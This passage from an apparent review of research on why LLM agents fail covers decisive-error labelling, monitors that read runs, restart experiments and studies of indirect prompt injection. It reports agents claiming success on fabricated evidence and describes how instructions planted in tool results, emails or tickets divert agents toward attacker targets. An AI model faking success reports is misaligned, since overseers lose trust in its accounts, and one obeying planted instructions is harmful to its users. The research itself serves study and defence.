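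Only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly after lock-in. In 24%, the agent continued for a median of 21 more steps, mostly trying to fix the wrong problem. In 26%, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence at some point, usually at or after lock-in. An agent's own reports are therefore least reliable from lock-in onward, which is when a supervisor most needs to know that something is wrong.

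### A monitor that reads along

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could have caught these failures while the runs were under way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs, cut off at various points. Half of the runs had ended in failure. The model didn't know how each run ended and had to judge whether the run had already passed lock-in.

When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it missed most locked-in runs. It flagged 18.2% of them when it received only the task's name, and 28.8% when it also received the task's main requirements.

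| Cause of the decisive error | Recall with the task name only | Recall with the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |

A monitor can detect a missing program or a dead server from the transcript whatever the task is, but it has almost no way to detect an ignored requirement unless it was given that requirement. Anyone who runs a monitor should therefore give it the full task description.

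Even with the requirements, the monitor flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before lock-in, and its median lead time was zero. This may be partly due to the labels. If a run was still recoverable when the annotators declared it locked in, the lack of an alarm may have been correct.

The precision of 82% also depends on the share of runs that fail. If only one run in ten failed, and a monitor caught 29% of the failures and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the good runs, only 56% of its alarms would be right. Monitors trained to decide when to intervene might do better than this general-purpose model.

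### Choosing one responsible step

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents with different roles pass messages to each other. The tasks were questions that required searching the web or working with files. In the resulting dataset, Who&When, annotators marked which agent made the decisive error in each run and at which step.

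They define a decisive error by a thought experiment. Let Z be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later actions so that they are correct too. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. Then step t is a decisive error if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Taken literally, this definition can attribute a failure to a mistake that the agent had already repaired. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3, repairs it at step 5 and makes a fatal mistake at step 20. If we correct step 3 and let everything afterwards go right, we also remove the fatal mistake. The run then succeeds, so step 3 is the earliest mistake that qualifies. Prefix value avoids this problem by letting the agent continue as it normally would, mistakes included.

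In practice, the three expert annotators used their judgement and looked for the most serious mistakes. They spent a total of 84 hours on the 184 runs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. Nobody ran the corrected versions to see whether they would succeed.

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tried to label the first failure in each run that the agents did not recover from. Their annotators first marked every failure in a run, including harmless ones, then worked backwards from the bad outcome. They labelled 115 runs, 44 of them from Who&When.

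On those 44 runs, the two groups of annotators chose the same step only 16 times. In one run, the Who&When annotators blamed step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't open some documents. Barke and colleagues noticed that the system got past this problem by handing the job to a file-handling agent. They blamed step 33, where that agent tried to open a file at a path that didn't exist. The two labels are 30 steps apart, so a supervisor would watch a different part of the run depending on which label they relied on.

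Some of this disagreement may be because a failed run often has more than one cause. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs from Who&When and a similar collection. They found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, including the 50 that the original labels had marked as decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331, and 7% were never repaired but made no difference. The remaining 31% persisted until the end, and later steps relied on them. That is about two uncorrected errors per run besides the decisive one, any of which may have been enough to cause the failure.

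If two errors are each enough to make a run fail, correcting only one of them will not prevent the failure. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the cause as the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right outcome, though for most purposes it still looks for a single step. *From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of each run to show how errors cause or amplify one another on the way to the failure. It covers 100 failed runs of browsing, customer-service and coding tasks, and rates how much repairing each error would help. AI agents drew the graphs, and the researchers discarded 50 further runs because the agents could not agree on them.

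### How well AI systems find the labelled step

People need 20 minutes or more to read the transcript of each run, so researchers would like to automate the work. In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried found the exact step where a run went wrong only 14.2% of the time. Newer systems do much better, mostly by breaking the job into parts.

Barke and colleagues generate rules from the tool descriptions, the company's policies and the run itself, then check every step against them. For example, when an agent working as a shop assistant reported 11 available T-shirts, their system produced a rule that counted the T-shirts in the database's reply. A language model then uses the list of broken rules to pick the step responsible for the failure. On one customer-service benchmark, adding this list raised the model's accuracy from 32% to 54%. Qi and colleagues accept an error only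 if their system can quote both the wrong statement and the text it contradicts. The system then checks whether the agent later corrected the error, and chooses among the errors that affected the outcome.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, and traces suspicious steps back to their source. Asking a recent model directly, with no special method, is now competitive too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Who&When runs, using models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the best exact-step accuracy in these studies.

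| Dataset | Task | Typical steps per run | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Troubleshooting cloud services | 3 | 83% | Barke and colleagues |
| Who&When, short runs | Web and file questions | 9 | 52% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, long runs | Web and file questions | 52 | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Who&When, all runs | Web and file questions | – | 53% | Deng and colleagues |
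| Who&When Pro | Various, with planted errors | – | 80% | Deng and colleagues |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 36 | 54% | Barke and colleagues |
| τ²-bench | Customer service | 29 | 53% | Qi and colleagues |
| GAIA | General assistance | 29 | 39% | Qi and colleagues |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 52 | 32% | Qi and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household | 60 | 26% | Qi and colleagues |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | 120 | 24% | Qi and colleagues |

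Part of the variation comes from the number of steps in a run. A random guess would be right about a third of the time in a three-step Flash run and less than 1% of the time in a typical SWE-Bench Pro run. For many purposes, a near miss is good enough. On τ-bench, Barke and colleagues' system came within five steps of the labeled step in 84% of runs.

The labels limit how high these scores can go. Qi and colleagues had three people label each of 110 failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro. In 24 of the runs, all three chose different steps, and the researchers left those runs out of the dataset. Before the annotators chose, three leading models had proposed a step for each run, using the correct specification and the details of the failed tests. The models' proposals matched the final human label in only 31% to 56% of the coding runs, even though the annotators had seen the proposals.

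Planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know where they put them. When asked once about the whole transcript, the model GLM-5.2 found 70% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro but chose the labelled step in only 18% of the natural failures in Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to spot, and many natural failures may have no single correct answer.

Accurate labels may matter less for improving agents than expected. Qi and colleagues turned each diagnosis into advice and let the agent retry its failed tasks, which raised average success across three sets of tasks from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model that simply read the failed run and named a step raised it to 87.3%. Some of both gains must come from the second attempt itself, and the experiment didn't include a second attempt without advice.

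### Steps that change the environment

Annotated records can also show what kind of step causes a run to fail. *SABER* (Cuadron Lafuente, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides agents' steps into those that change the environment, such as cancelling an order or editing a file, and those that only gather information. It studies runs on τ-bench, where agents serve airline and shop customers, and on SWE-bench Verified, where they fix software bugs. It looks for deviations, which are steps where the agent's action departs from a successful course.

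On τ-bench, each additional deviation in a step that changed the environment cut the odds of success by 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks for the most affected model in each domain. Deviations in other steps had little or no effect. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, a 92% cut in the odds lowers that chance to 24%, and a 96% cut lowers it to 14%.

The contrast comes partly from how the benchmark scores runs. Customer-service tests of this kind check whether the database ends up in the right state, so a wrong cancellation fails the test almost by definition, while an unnecessary search does not change the database.

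A statistical comparison may also identify the wrong step as the cause. If an agent misreads a refund policy and then issues the wrong refund, both steps deviate, but the refund is more closely tied to the result. In resampling experiments on maths answers, a calculation similarly seemed decisive although an earlier plan had made it almost inevitable.

One of the τ²-bench runs that Qi and colleagues describe fits this pattern. A customer wanted to spend at most $200 on changes to a booking, and at step 25 the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class for $152. The airline's rules required the same class on all flights in a booking. The agent then made several failed payment attempts and passed the customer to a human. The annotators blamed step 25, a message that changed nothing in the database.

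Still, steps that change the environment are a practical place for a check, because an agent can repeat a bad search but may not be able to undo a cancellation. Cuadron Lafuente and colleagues built a safeguard that makes the agent reflect and verify before each such step, and also removes outdated material from its context. With Qwen3-Thinking, the relative gains in success rate were 28% on the airline tasks, 11% on the shop tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude, they were 9% and 7% on the two customer-service sets. These results don't separate the benefit of checking before these steps from that of cleaning up the context, or show how much the agent would have gained from the same number of checks at other steps.

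### Do errors cluster early?

The early errors on Terminal-Bench don't seem typical of agents in general. Qi and colleagues labelled 400 failed customer-service runs from τ²-bench and 86 coding runs from SWE-Bench Pro, and found that decisive errors often came in the middle of a run or later. They explain that the agents first gathered information, by questioning the customer or exploring the code, and made their important decisions afterwards. Cuadron Lafuente and colleagues likewise found that errors on their tasks became more common as the context grew, because agents drifted from their role and acted on outdated constraints.

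For web tasks, there is no reliable answer to when an agent is most vulnerable. Two groups labelled the 44 most closely studied runs and disagreed about which step caused the failure in 28 of them.

Both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro involve coding, so the type of task can't fully explain the difference. SWE-Bench Pro runs are much longer, so an agent has more to read before it commits to anything. The models also differ. All seven in *Failure as a Process* date from 2025, and none passed more than 45% of the tasks in any scaffold. The SWE-Bench Pro runs came from newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A model that no longer makes simple mistakes about its surroundings, such as which directory it is in, might fail later and for different reasons.

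Zhao and colleagues also left out runs that timed out or broke off, which could matter because the agent may have gone wrong late or gradually in many of them. A supervisor who watched only the first ten steps would have seen more than half of the decisive errors in their data, but probably few of those on SWE-Bench Pro, where an average run lasts 120 steps.

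## Restarting agents from points inside their failed runs

When two groups of annotators blame different steps for the same failure, restarting the agent before and after each of those steps can show where its chance of success fell. Shen and colleagues did this for 47 failed runs of a coding agent, using 15,576 continuations.

Their agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, in a simple scaffold called mini-swe-agent. Its tasks were to fix real bugs in Python projects from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 100 steps per task. It first attempted 150 tasks eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the runs. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. The failed runs used in the study came only from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times, because an agent has little prefix value to lose on tasks it nearly always fails and produces few failures to study on tasks it nearly always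 solves.

### Rebuilding the environment

Shen and colleagues restored the files as they stood partway through a failed run by starting a fresh copy of the task's software environment and re-running the recorded commands in order. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the original record, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file names. They discarded about a quarter of the runs because something else differed, mostly because a command had printed a random value.

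They saved the rebuilt environment at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and one step before the end. To restart the agent from a saved point, they gave it the conversation recorded up to then and let it continue with a new random seed, without any hint that something had gone wrong. The agent had only the steps remaining from its original 100, and they used the project's tests to check whether it had succeeded.

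A restored environment can look identical to the original and still behave differently. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored exact snapshots of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then carried out a fixed series of actions. When tools failed 20% of the time, the restored run differed from the original in 20 of 24 cases, because the snapshots didn't record the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers. Copies restored from the same snapshot always matched each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The differences never changed the final result of the task, but they might have if a model had been reacting to them. None of the rerun studies that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports measuring how closely its restored runs match the originals.

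Shen and colleagues compared every rebuilt step with the original record. For five runs, they also checked that continuations from the beginning succeeded about as often as ordinary attempts at the task. They had only eight of each, so this check could have detected only a large difference.

### How the search narrows to a step

Running 32 continuations from every step of a typical 75-step run would take 2,400 continuations. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 by searching in stages:

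1. They ran eight continuations from every saved point.
2. Where the success rates at two neighbouring saved points differed by at least 0.25, they ran eight more from the midpoint. They then repeated this in the half with the larger drop, until the drop lay between two consecutive steps.
3. They increased the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. They looked for the earliest step after which the agent had almost no chance.
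5. They ran at least 16 continuations on both sides of steps that AI judges had blamed for the failure.

As formulas, the drop at step t and its share of the total loss, both familiar from the time-zone example, are

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

ρₜ = Δₜ / p(x)

where p(x) is the agent's success rate on task x before it takes any step. The estimates go up and down by chance, and each chance rise creates a false drop after it. The researchers therefore fitted a curve that can stay level or fall but never rise, and took the decisive step from that curve.

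To certify a point of no return, they required 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success was below 0.15. A step with 24 continuations meets this requirement only if all of them fail, which puts the upper limit on the chance at 0.10. A single success raises the limit to 0.19. The certificate therefore means that this agent would rarely recover from that step, though someone else might still be able to rescue the run.

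Even this can be wrong about a particular run. The definition requires the agent's chance of success to stay low at every later step, but the search doesn't test them all. In one run on Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, the certified point was step 76, yet all eight continuations from step 96 succeeded. The agent had apparently found a way to recover that it rarely finds. The original run still failed, with the agent losing most of its chance of success in the last few steps.

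### Two failed runs

One task was to fix a bug in the spacing between subfigures in matplotlib, a plotting library. The agent solved it in two of its eight ordinary attempts. In one of the failed attempts, it confirmed the bug and, at step 5, read the code for the SubFigure class. Nine of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6 it decided that another class, GridSpec, must handle the spacing, and searched for that instead. None of the 32 continuations from this point succeeded.

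The search command changed nothing on the computer and would have looked harmless to anyone watching. The idea behind it caused the damage, because it stayed in the agent's context and guided what the agent did next. The agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full at step 17, first edited the code at step 23 and got its first sign of failure at step 31. Three of the four AI judges blamed step 17. The fourth blamed step 49, where the agent ran some tests that passed.

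A run on SymPy, an algebra library, went wrong more slowly. Six of eight continuations succeeded after step 5, and 20 of 32 after step 7, when the agent began to suspect the wrong function. By step 17 its chance of success had fallen to about 0.38, and at step 28 it reached the certified point of no return. The largest single drop in that chance accounted for only a fifth of the total loss.

### Where the agent lost its chance of success

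Across the 47 runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through. In 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The steps up to the first edit made up about 46% of an average run, so if the decisive steps had fallen at random, about 22 of them would have come that early. The agent therefore lost many of these tasks while it was still exploring.

Steps that only read something made up 81% of decisive steps and 75% of all steps, a difference of about three decisive steps across 47 runs. Reading steps were therefore hardly more dangerous than others, and a supervisor who checked only those would still have to check three quarters of all steps. Edits made up only 6% of decisive steps. *SABER* tied failure to steps that changed the environment, but its statistics can't show whether the agent's chance of success had already fallen before those steps, which restarts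 can show.

Shen and colleagues called a failure sudden if one drop accounted for at least half of the total loss, which made 17 runs sudden collapses and 30 gradual declines. In tests on artificial curves, their method misclassified up to 21% of sudden collapses but only 1% of gradual declines, so the true number of sudden collapses may be somewhat higher. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, with a median of two steps in sudden collapses and 13 in gradual declines.

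### Gradual declines and the idea of a decisive moment

By this definition, even a gradual decline has a decisive step, because one drop has to be the largest, but that step isn't necessarily important. In the SymPy run, replacing the worst step with the agent's average behaviour would have raised the chance of success by only about 0.12.

The largest of several similar drops is also hard to identify. To test the search, Shen and colleagues treated each fitted curve as the truth and simulated the whole procedure 20 times. The search found the exact decisive step in 28% of simulations and came within three steps in 47%. It found the exact step in 39% of simulations for sudden collapses and 22% for gradual declines. More continuations would help with a sudden collapse, but if twenty steps each do a little damage, knowing which one did slightly more is of little use.

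A supervisor can still act on a gradual decline without knowing which step caused it. If the agent's chance of success has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2, a fresh start or a good hint may recover most of the loss, whether the drop took one step or ten. A gradual decline also gives the supervisor more time to act, since a check at any of several steps could come early enough.

Some runs recovered before they failed. In one run on Django, a web framework, two of eight continuations succeeded from step 60 and all eight from step 70. The fitted curve never rises, so it can't show this recovery. Only two of the 47 runs had a recovery too large to be chance, but with only eight continuations from most points, the experiment would have missed smaller ones.

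### Labels compared with measured success

Shen and colleagues gave the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones to four AI judges: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3. For each run, each judge named the first mistake or answered that there was none. On the failed runs, the judges named a first mistake 162 times and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

| Position of the label | Number of labels |
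|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 |
| On the decisive drop | 7 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

Only about 4% of the labels matched the measured decisive step. This comparison is harsh, because the search for that step would often pick a different one if repeated. At 66% of the labels, the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at all. This result is more telling because it doesn't depend on finding the decisive step.

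But it doesn't prove those steps were harmless. With 16 continuations on each side, a real fall from 0.45 to 0.35 would go unnoticed about a third of the time. Many labels also came so late that the agent already had almost no chance of success.

The newer judges did better than chance. The steps labeled by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, together with one step on either side, accounted for 16% of the total loss on average, compared with 4% for a randomly chosen step. But these two judges also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

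A human annotator with a software background read 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones, without knowing how they had ended. The annotator reported a mistake in only one successful run but was little better at finding the decisive drop in the failed ones. Of 23 labels, two fell on that drop and ten came after the point of no return. The researchers could test ten of the 23 labels, and at five of those the agent's chance of success didn't fall.

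The labels may still correctly identify mistakes. The judges looked for an action that was wrong given the evidence, whereas a drop shows only that the agent did worse after a step than before it. A reasonable search can lead the agent towards a bad idea without being a mistake. A real mistake may also hardly change the agent's chance of success, if the agent would nearly always have made the same mistake or corrected it later. Almost a third of the labels fell on edits, where a wrong idea becomes visible in the code.

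*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) found a similar gap between how useful a text looks and what it does for an agent. The experiment took an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, deleted one document at a time from what it had read, and reran the search from that step. It also tested whether each document helped a model answer the question directly. Over 23,322 such tests, the effect of deleting a document was almost unrelated to how much it helped the model answer directly, with a correlation of −0.026.

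About 36% of the documents helped the agent even though they were no use for answering the question directly. For example, one question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document gave her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. Without the name, the agent could not have searched for the party. The 36% figure may be too high, because the researchers reran each search only once and counted any net worsening as evidence that the document had helped.

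### What restarting gained

If a run is going badly, it may be better to abandon it and start again. Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step t at which

R(x, B − t) − V(hₜ) ≥ 0.10

where R is the chance that a fresh run will succeed within the remaining steps. They used the measured curves and the original eight attempts at each task to calculate what various restart rules would achieve.

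| When the agent starts again | Success on runs that would have failed | Success on all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| Measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Decisive step | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Point of no return | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
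| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Over all runs, restarting at the measured point raised expected success by 0.13, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. But the researchers scored the two kinds of rule differently. They had no curves for successful runs, so they assumed that the measured rules would never interrupt one. For the judges' rules, they counted the successes that would have been lost by restarting successful runs.

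Among failed runs, the two GPT-6 judges did slightly better than the measured restart point, and always restarting at step 10 did better than either judge. The measured rules' advantage in this calculation therefore comes from not restarting successful runs. If a run were known to be failing, restarting early enough to leave time for another attempt would matter much more than choosing the exact step.

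The researchers also tried real restarts for the 30 runs that had a restart point. For each, they ran the agent afresh eight times with only the remaining steps. The agent succeeded in 39% of these restarts, compared with the 45% they had predicted and the 26% they expected if the original runs had continued.

In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting there can't help, and those restarts succeeded 26% of the time, compared with an estimated 27% for continuing. In the other 17 runs, restarts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for continuing. This is good evidence that restarting helps once a run has started to go wrong. The researchers didn't try real restarts at the judges' labels, so the comparison involving those labels relies only on the calculation.

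### The second agent and the limits of the measurements

Shen and colleagues repeated the study with Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model that succeeded in 34% of its runs. The results, from 60 failed runs and 20,720 continuations, were similar. The median decisive step came 27% of the way through, and 40 failures were gradual and 20 sudden. At 63% of the labels they tested, the agent's chance of success didn't fall. The gain from restarting at the measured point was smaller, at 0.05, because a fresh attempt by a weaker agent is less likely to succeed.

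The second agent ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations, far above the 35% limit that the researchers had set for a reliable measurement. When they gave it all 100 steps again at each restart, the decisive step moved later in all ten runs they checked. The first agent ran out of steps in 31% of its continuations. With a full budget, its decisive step stayed within three steps of the original estimate in six of ten runs and moved later in the other four. So some of the measured loss reflects a lack of time to recover rather than a bad decision.

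Both agents are Qwen models in the same scaffold on the same benchmark, so their agreement is weak evidence about web browsing, customer service or the strongest current models. Like the search for pivotal tokens, the study also left out tasks that the agent nearly always solves. On those tasks, its chance of success may stay high until a rare late mistake.

### Repairing a run by changing one step

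Other researchers restart the agent with a correction instead of letting it continue unaided. This measures how well the correction works at a given step, which may differ greatly from how much the agent's chance of success fell at that step.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this with teams of agents that search the web or solve maths problems. The system divides a failed run into separate attempts, each beginning with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the plan or an instruction there. The system then restores the state at that step and reruns the agents three times. The reruns succeeded 18% to 28% of the time on web and general-assistant tasks, and 49% of the time on maths problems.

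Reruns failed to confirm many of the guesses about what went wrong. On the web and general-assistant tasks, only 15% to 35% of the guesses led to corrections that succeeded in at least two of the three reruns. Another 14% to 24% were refuted, because the agents followed the correction and still made little or no progress. For example, the model attributed one failure to an agent being unable to find a file. The agent had already opened the file, so telling it to do so changed nothing. Most of the remaining tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the instruction.

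Ma and colleagues agree with Shen and colleagues that asking for a single step responsible for a failure is often a mistake, but for a different reason. Ma and colleagues found that several corrections could each rescue the same run. They also re-examined 29 human labels from the Who&When dataset and judged 14 to be uncertain. In nine of those 14 cases, the run contained several attempts, each with its own possible error.

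Their experiment did not measure how often the agents would have succeeded if rerun from the same point without a correction. Canale and Soulis (2026) added this control in *ReplayRCA*. They used a simulated online shop whose agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock, and selected 62 failures that the agents usually repeated when rerun. An AI model read each failed run and chose one step and a replacement action for it. The agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from the original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

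The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, and the weakest raised it by 32. Rerunning the agents from random steps with their original actions led to success in 28% of runs, which is as high as the success rates in *DoVer* outside maths. The agents and tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that some of the successes in *DoVer* may have come from just trying again.

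The models chose steps that came, on average, 80% of the way through the run, whereas the typical decisive step in the coding study came at 28%. These figures don't conflict, because the best place to repair a run can be long after the decisive step. For example, if an agent overlooks a policy document early on, a model can still save the run by making the agent read the document just before it issues the refund.

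One run had at least two steps where a correction helped and another where a correction hurt. Nine models each rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five with its original email. At step 34, three models replaced the agent's action with an order lookup. Two of these corrections led to success in three of five attempts, compared with none for the original action. Another model changed a refund at step 42, just before the email, and the agent's success fell from three in five attempts to none.

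How often a model agreed with others about the location of an error was again a poor guide to how well it could repair the run. For each run, Canale and Soulis labeled as the error the step that most of the other models had chosen. GPT-6 Astra matched this label most often, in 87% of the runs, but ranked only eighth at repairing them.

One experiment seems to support human labels. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) had annotators mark the earliest decisive error in 102 failed coding runs. For 30 of these, the annotators replaced the marked step with a corrected version and restarted the agent from there, and it succeeded all 30 times. The researchers had included only runs that failed exactly one test, which may have made them easier to repair.

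They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the marked step was the only cause. They report no reruns without a correction and no tests of the same correction at another step. A correction written by someone who has studied the failure may also tell the agent something it would not have worked out itself. In the matplotlib run, telling the agent at step 17 which class to change might well have saved the run, although the agent's chance of succeeding without help had been close to zero since step 6. A labelled step can therefore be a good place to help the agent even if the agent went wrong at a different step.

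### When no agent could recover

A stricter definition of a point of no return is a step after which even a perfect agent could not finish the task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, looked for such steps in 596 failed customer-service runs on τ-bench. They replayed each run and checked, after every change to the database, whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. They found such a step in only 66 runs (11%). The figure was about 2% for shop tasks and nearly 40% for airline tasks.

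In the other 89%, the agent had usually stopped too early or handed the customer to a human. Labels for such failures often point to the last step by convention. In the datasets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always names the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels. On failures with a step that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance.

Shen and colleagues certified a point of no return in all 47 of their coding runs, but they measured whether the same agent would recover without help. In most of the failed customer-service runs, someone who noticed what was missing could still have rescued the run at the end. A supervisor who can do part of the work, or give the agent information it lacks, may therefore still be able to help long after the agent's own point of no return.

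## Adding or removing text at different steps of an agent's run

A supervisor can change what an agent reads by supplying a missing fact, an attacker by planting an instruction in a web page, and a harness by replacing old messages with a summary. Experimenters can make each of these changes and see how the run turns out. Some of these experiments also measure exposure and susceptibility, the two factors in expected damage that restarts don't measure.

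The attacks in this section are all indirect prompt injections, in which the user is honest but an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. Markers in the model's context show where a tool's result begins and ends, but the model may still treat a sentence inside the result as an instruction.

### An instruction in the first to fifth tool result

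*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as an agent on 20 office tasks, such as listing the week's meetings or summarising a financial report. Each task came with three tools and a natural order for using them. Rashidi hid an instruction in one of the first five tool results and ran each task once for each position. A run counted as diverted if the agent took an action involving the attacker's chosen target, such as an email address.

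The instruction diverted 60% of runs when it was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third, and none in the fourth or fifth. Many runs ended before the agent reached the planted text, so this drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent becomes much harder to mislead as it works. For example, when the user asked about the week's meetings, the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the second tool, the contact list, where the instruction was planted.

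The counts distinguish between the two explanations. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true rate behind each count.

| Position of the instruction | Runs that reached it (of 20) | Runs diverted | Share of all runs | Share of runs that reached it | 95% interval for that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% | 44–84% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% | 25–84% |
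| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% | 8–64% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0–49% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0–79% |

Exposure fell from 0.90 at the first result to 0.35 at the second. If susceptibility had stayed at 0.67, the drop in exposure alone would have cut the success rate from 60% to 0.35 × 0.67, or 23%. Exposure therefore accounts for about 37 of the 40 points lost between the two results. Exposure was no lower at the third result, so the further fall to 10% must come from susceptibility or chance.

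The difference between the first and third results could well be due to chance. The agent was diverted in 12 of 18 runs at the first result and 2 of 7 at the third, which gives p = 0.18 on Fisher's exact test. Three more diversions at the third result would have put its rate above the rate at the first. Pooling all the later positions gives 6 of 19 and a borderline p of 0.05, but that comparison includes the fourth and fifth results, which no task required the agent to read, and runs that got that far were unusual.

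The runs that reached later results also involved different tasks. File tasks often reached the second result because an agent has to find a file before it can read it. In these tasks, the attack worked in three of four runs at the second result, compared with two of four at the first. Each task also used a different tool at each position. One of the two successes at the third position came from a run in which the agent skipped ahead to the third tool.

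Rashidi suggests that by the third result the agent has read enough ordinary material for the planted text to seem out of place, but offers this only as a hypothesis and lists several alternatives, including the difference in tasks. Changing the wording of the instruction while keeping it in the first result moved the success rate between 25% and 75%, with almost no change in exposure. That range is about as wide as the whole decline with position, although with 20 runs per wording, some of it could be chance.

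Claude Haiku 4.5, a newer small model from Anthropic, never followed the instruction at any position. But when the instruction was in the first result, the model called a tool in only 11 of its 20 runs. Following the instruction in none of those 11 runs is compatible with a true susceptibility of up to about 26%. In the other nine, the model was safe only because it answered without looking anything up, which doesn't help a user who needs the reading done.

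### Time or type of source?

*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested timing in much longer runs. Language models built simulated services, such as a hospital billing system, and wrote tasks that took about 16 steps on average. An attacking program monitored an ordinary run and listed the places where the agent would read planted text. It then planted text at the earliest of these places, the second earliest or a random one. Earlier placement diverted agents more often.

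This result has the same weakness as Rashidi's. The earliest place and a later one are different parts of the service, perhaps a patient's message and an invoice note, so the agent may trust one more than the other. The agent may also skip a later place that it happened to visit in the ordinary run. Mou and colleagues used only one style of attack for the comparison.

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) kept the type of source the same. The agents controlled a computer by looking at its screen, and they saw the planted text either in the first message or in a later one, such as the last email in the inbox. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to the late message and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to the early one. Both models are now old, but opposite results from two successive versions of one model are poor evidence for a general rule about timing.

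The user's task made a much larger difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97% of runs when it had to reply to emails, but in 17% when it only had to summarise them. Cao and colleagues explain that a request to write or send a message seems less out of place when the agent is already doing that kind of work. If so, an agent may be most susceptible at steps where its own work resembles what the attacker wants, whether those steps come early or late in the run.

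Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Where You Inject Matters*. Their task required an agent to read a Slack chat, a GitHub comment, a Confluence wiki page and a Jira ticket. They wrote versions of the task for all 24 reading orders and planted text in one source at a time, making 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4. Each source came first, second, third and last equally often, which separated the effect of position from the effect of source type. The rates below count only runs in which the agent read the planted text.

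| Reading order | Diverted (95% interval) | Source | Diverted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% (4.4–10.4) | Slack | 6.9% (4.7–10.1) |
| Second | 3.5% (1.9–6.2) | GitHub | 5.8% (3.9–8.8) |
| Third | 5.4% (3.4–8.7) | Confluence | 4.1% (2.4–6.9) |
| Fourth | 4.9% (3.0–7.9) | Jira | 1.4% (0.4–4.8) |

There is no steady decline with reading order. The sources differ more, though their intervals also mostly overlap. The experiment used a single task and a model that seldom followed the text, and the intervals are wide enough to allow a moderate effect of time. But it is the only one of these experiments that varied time and source independently, and its results suggest that source matters more.

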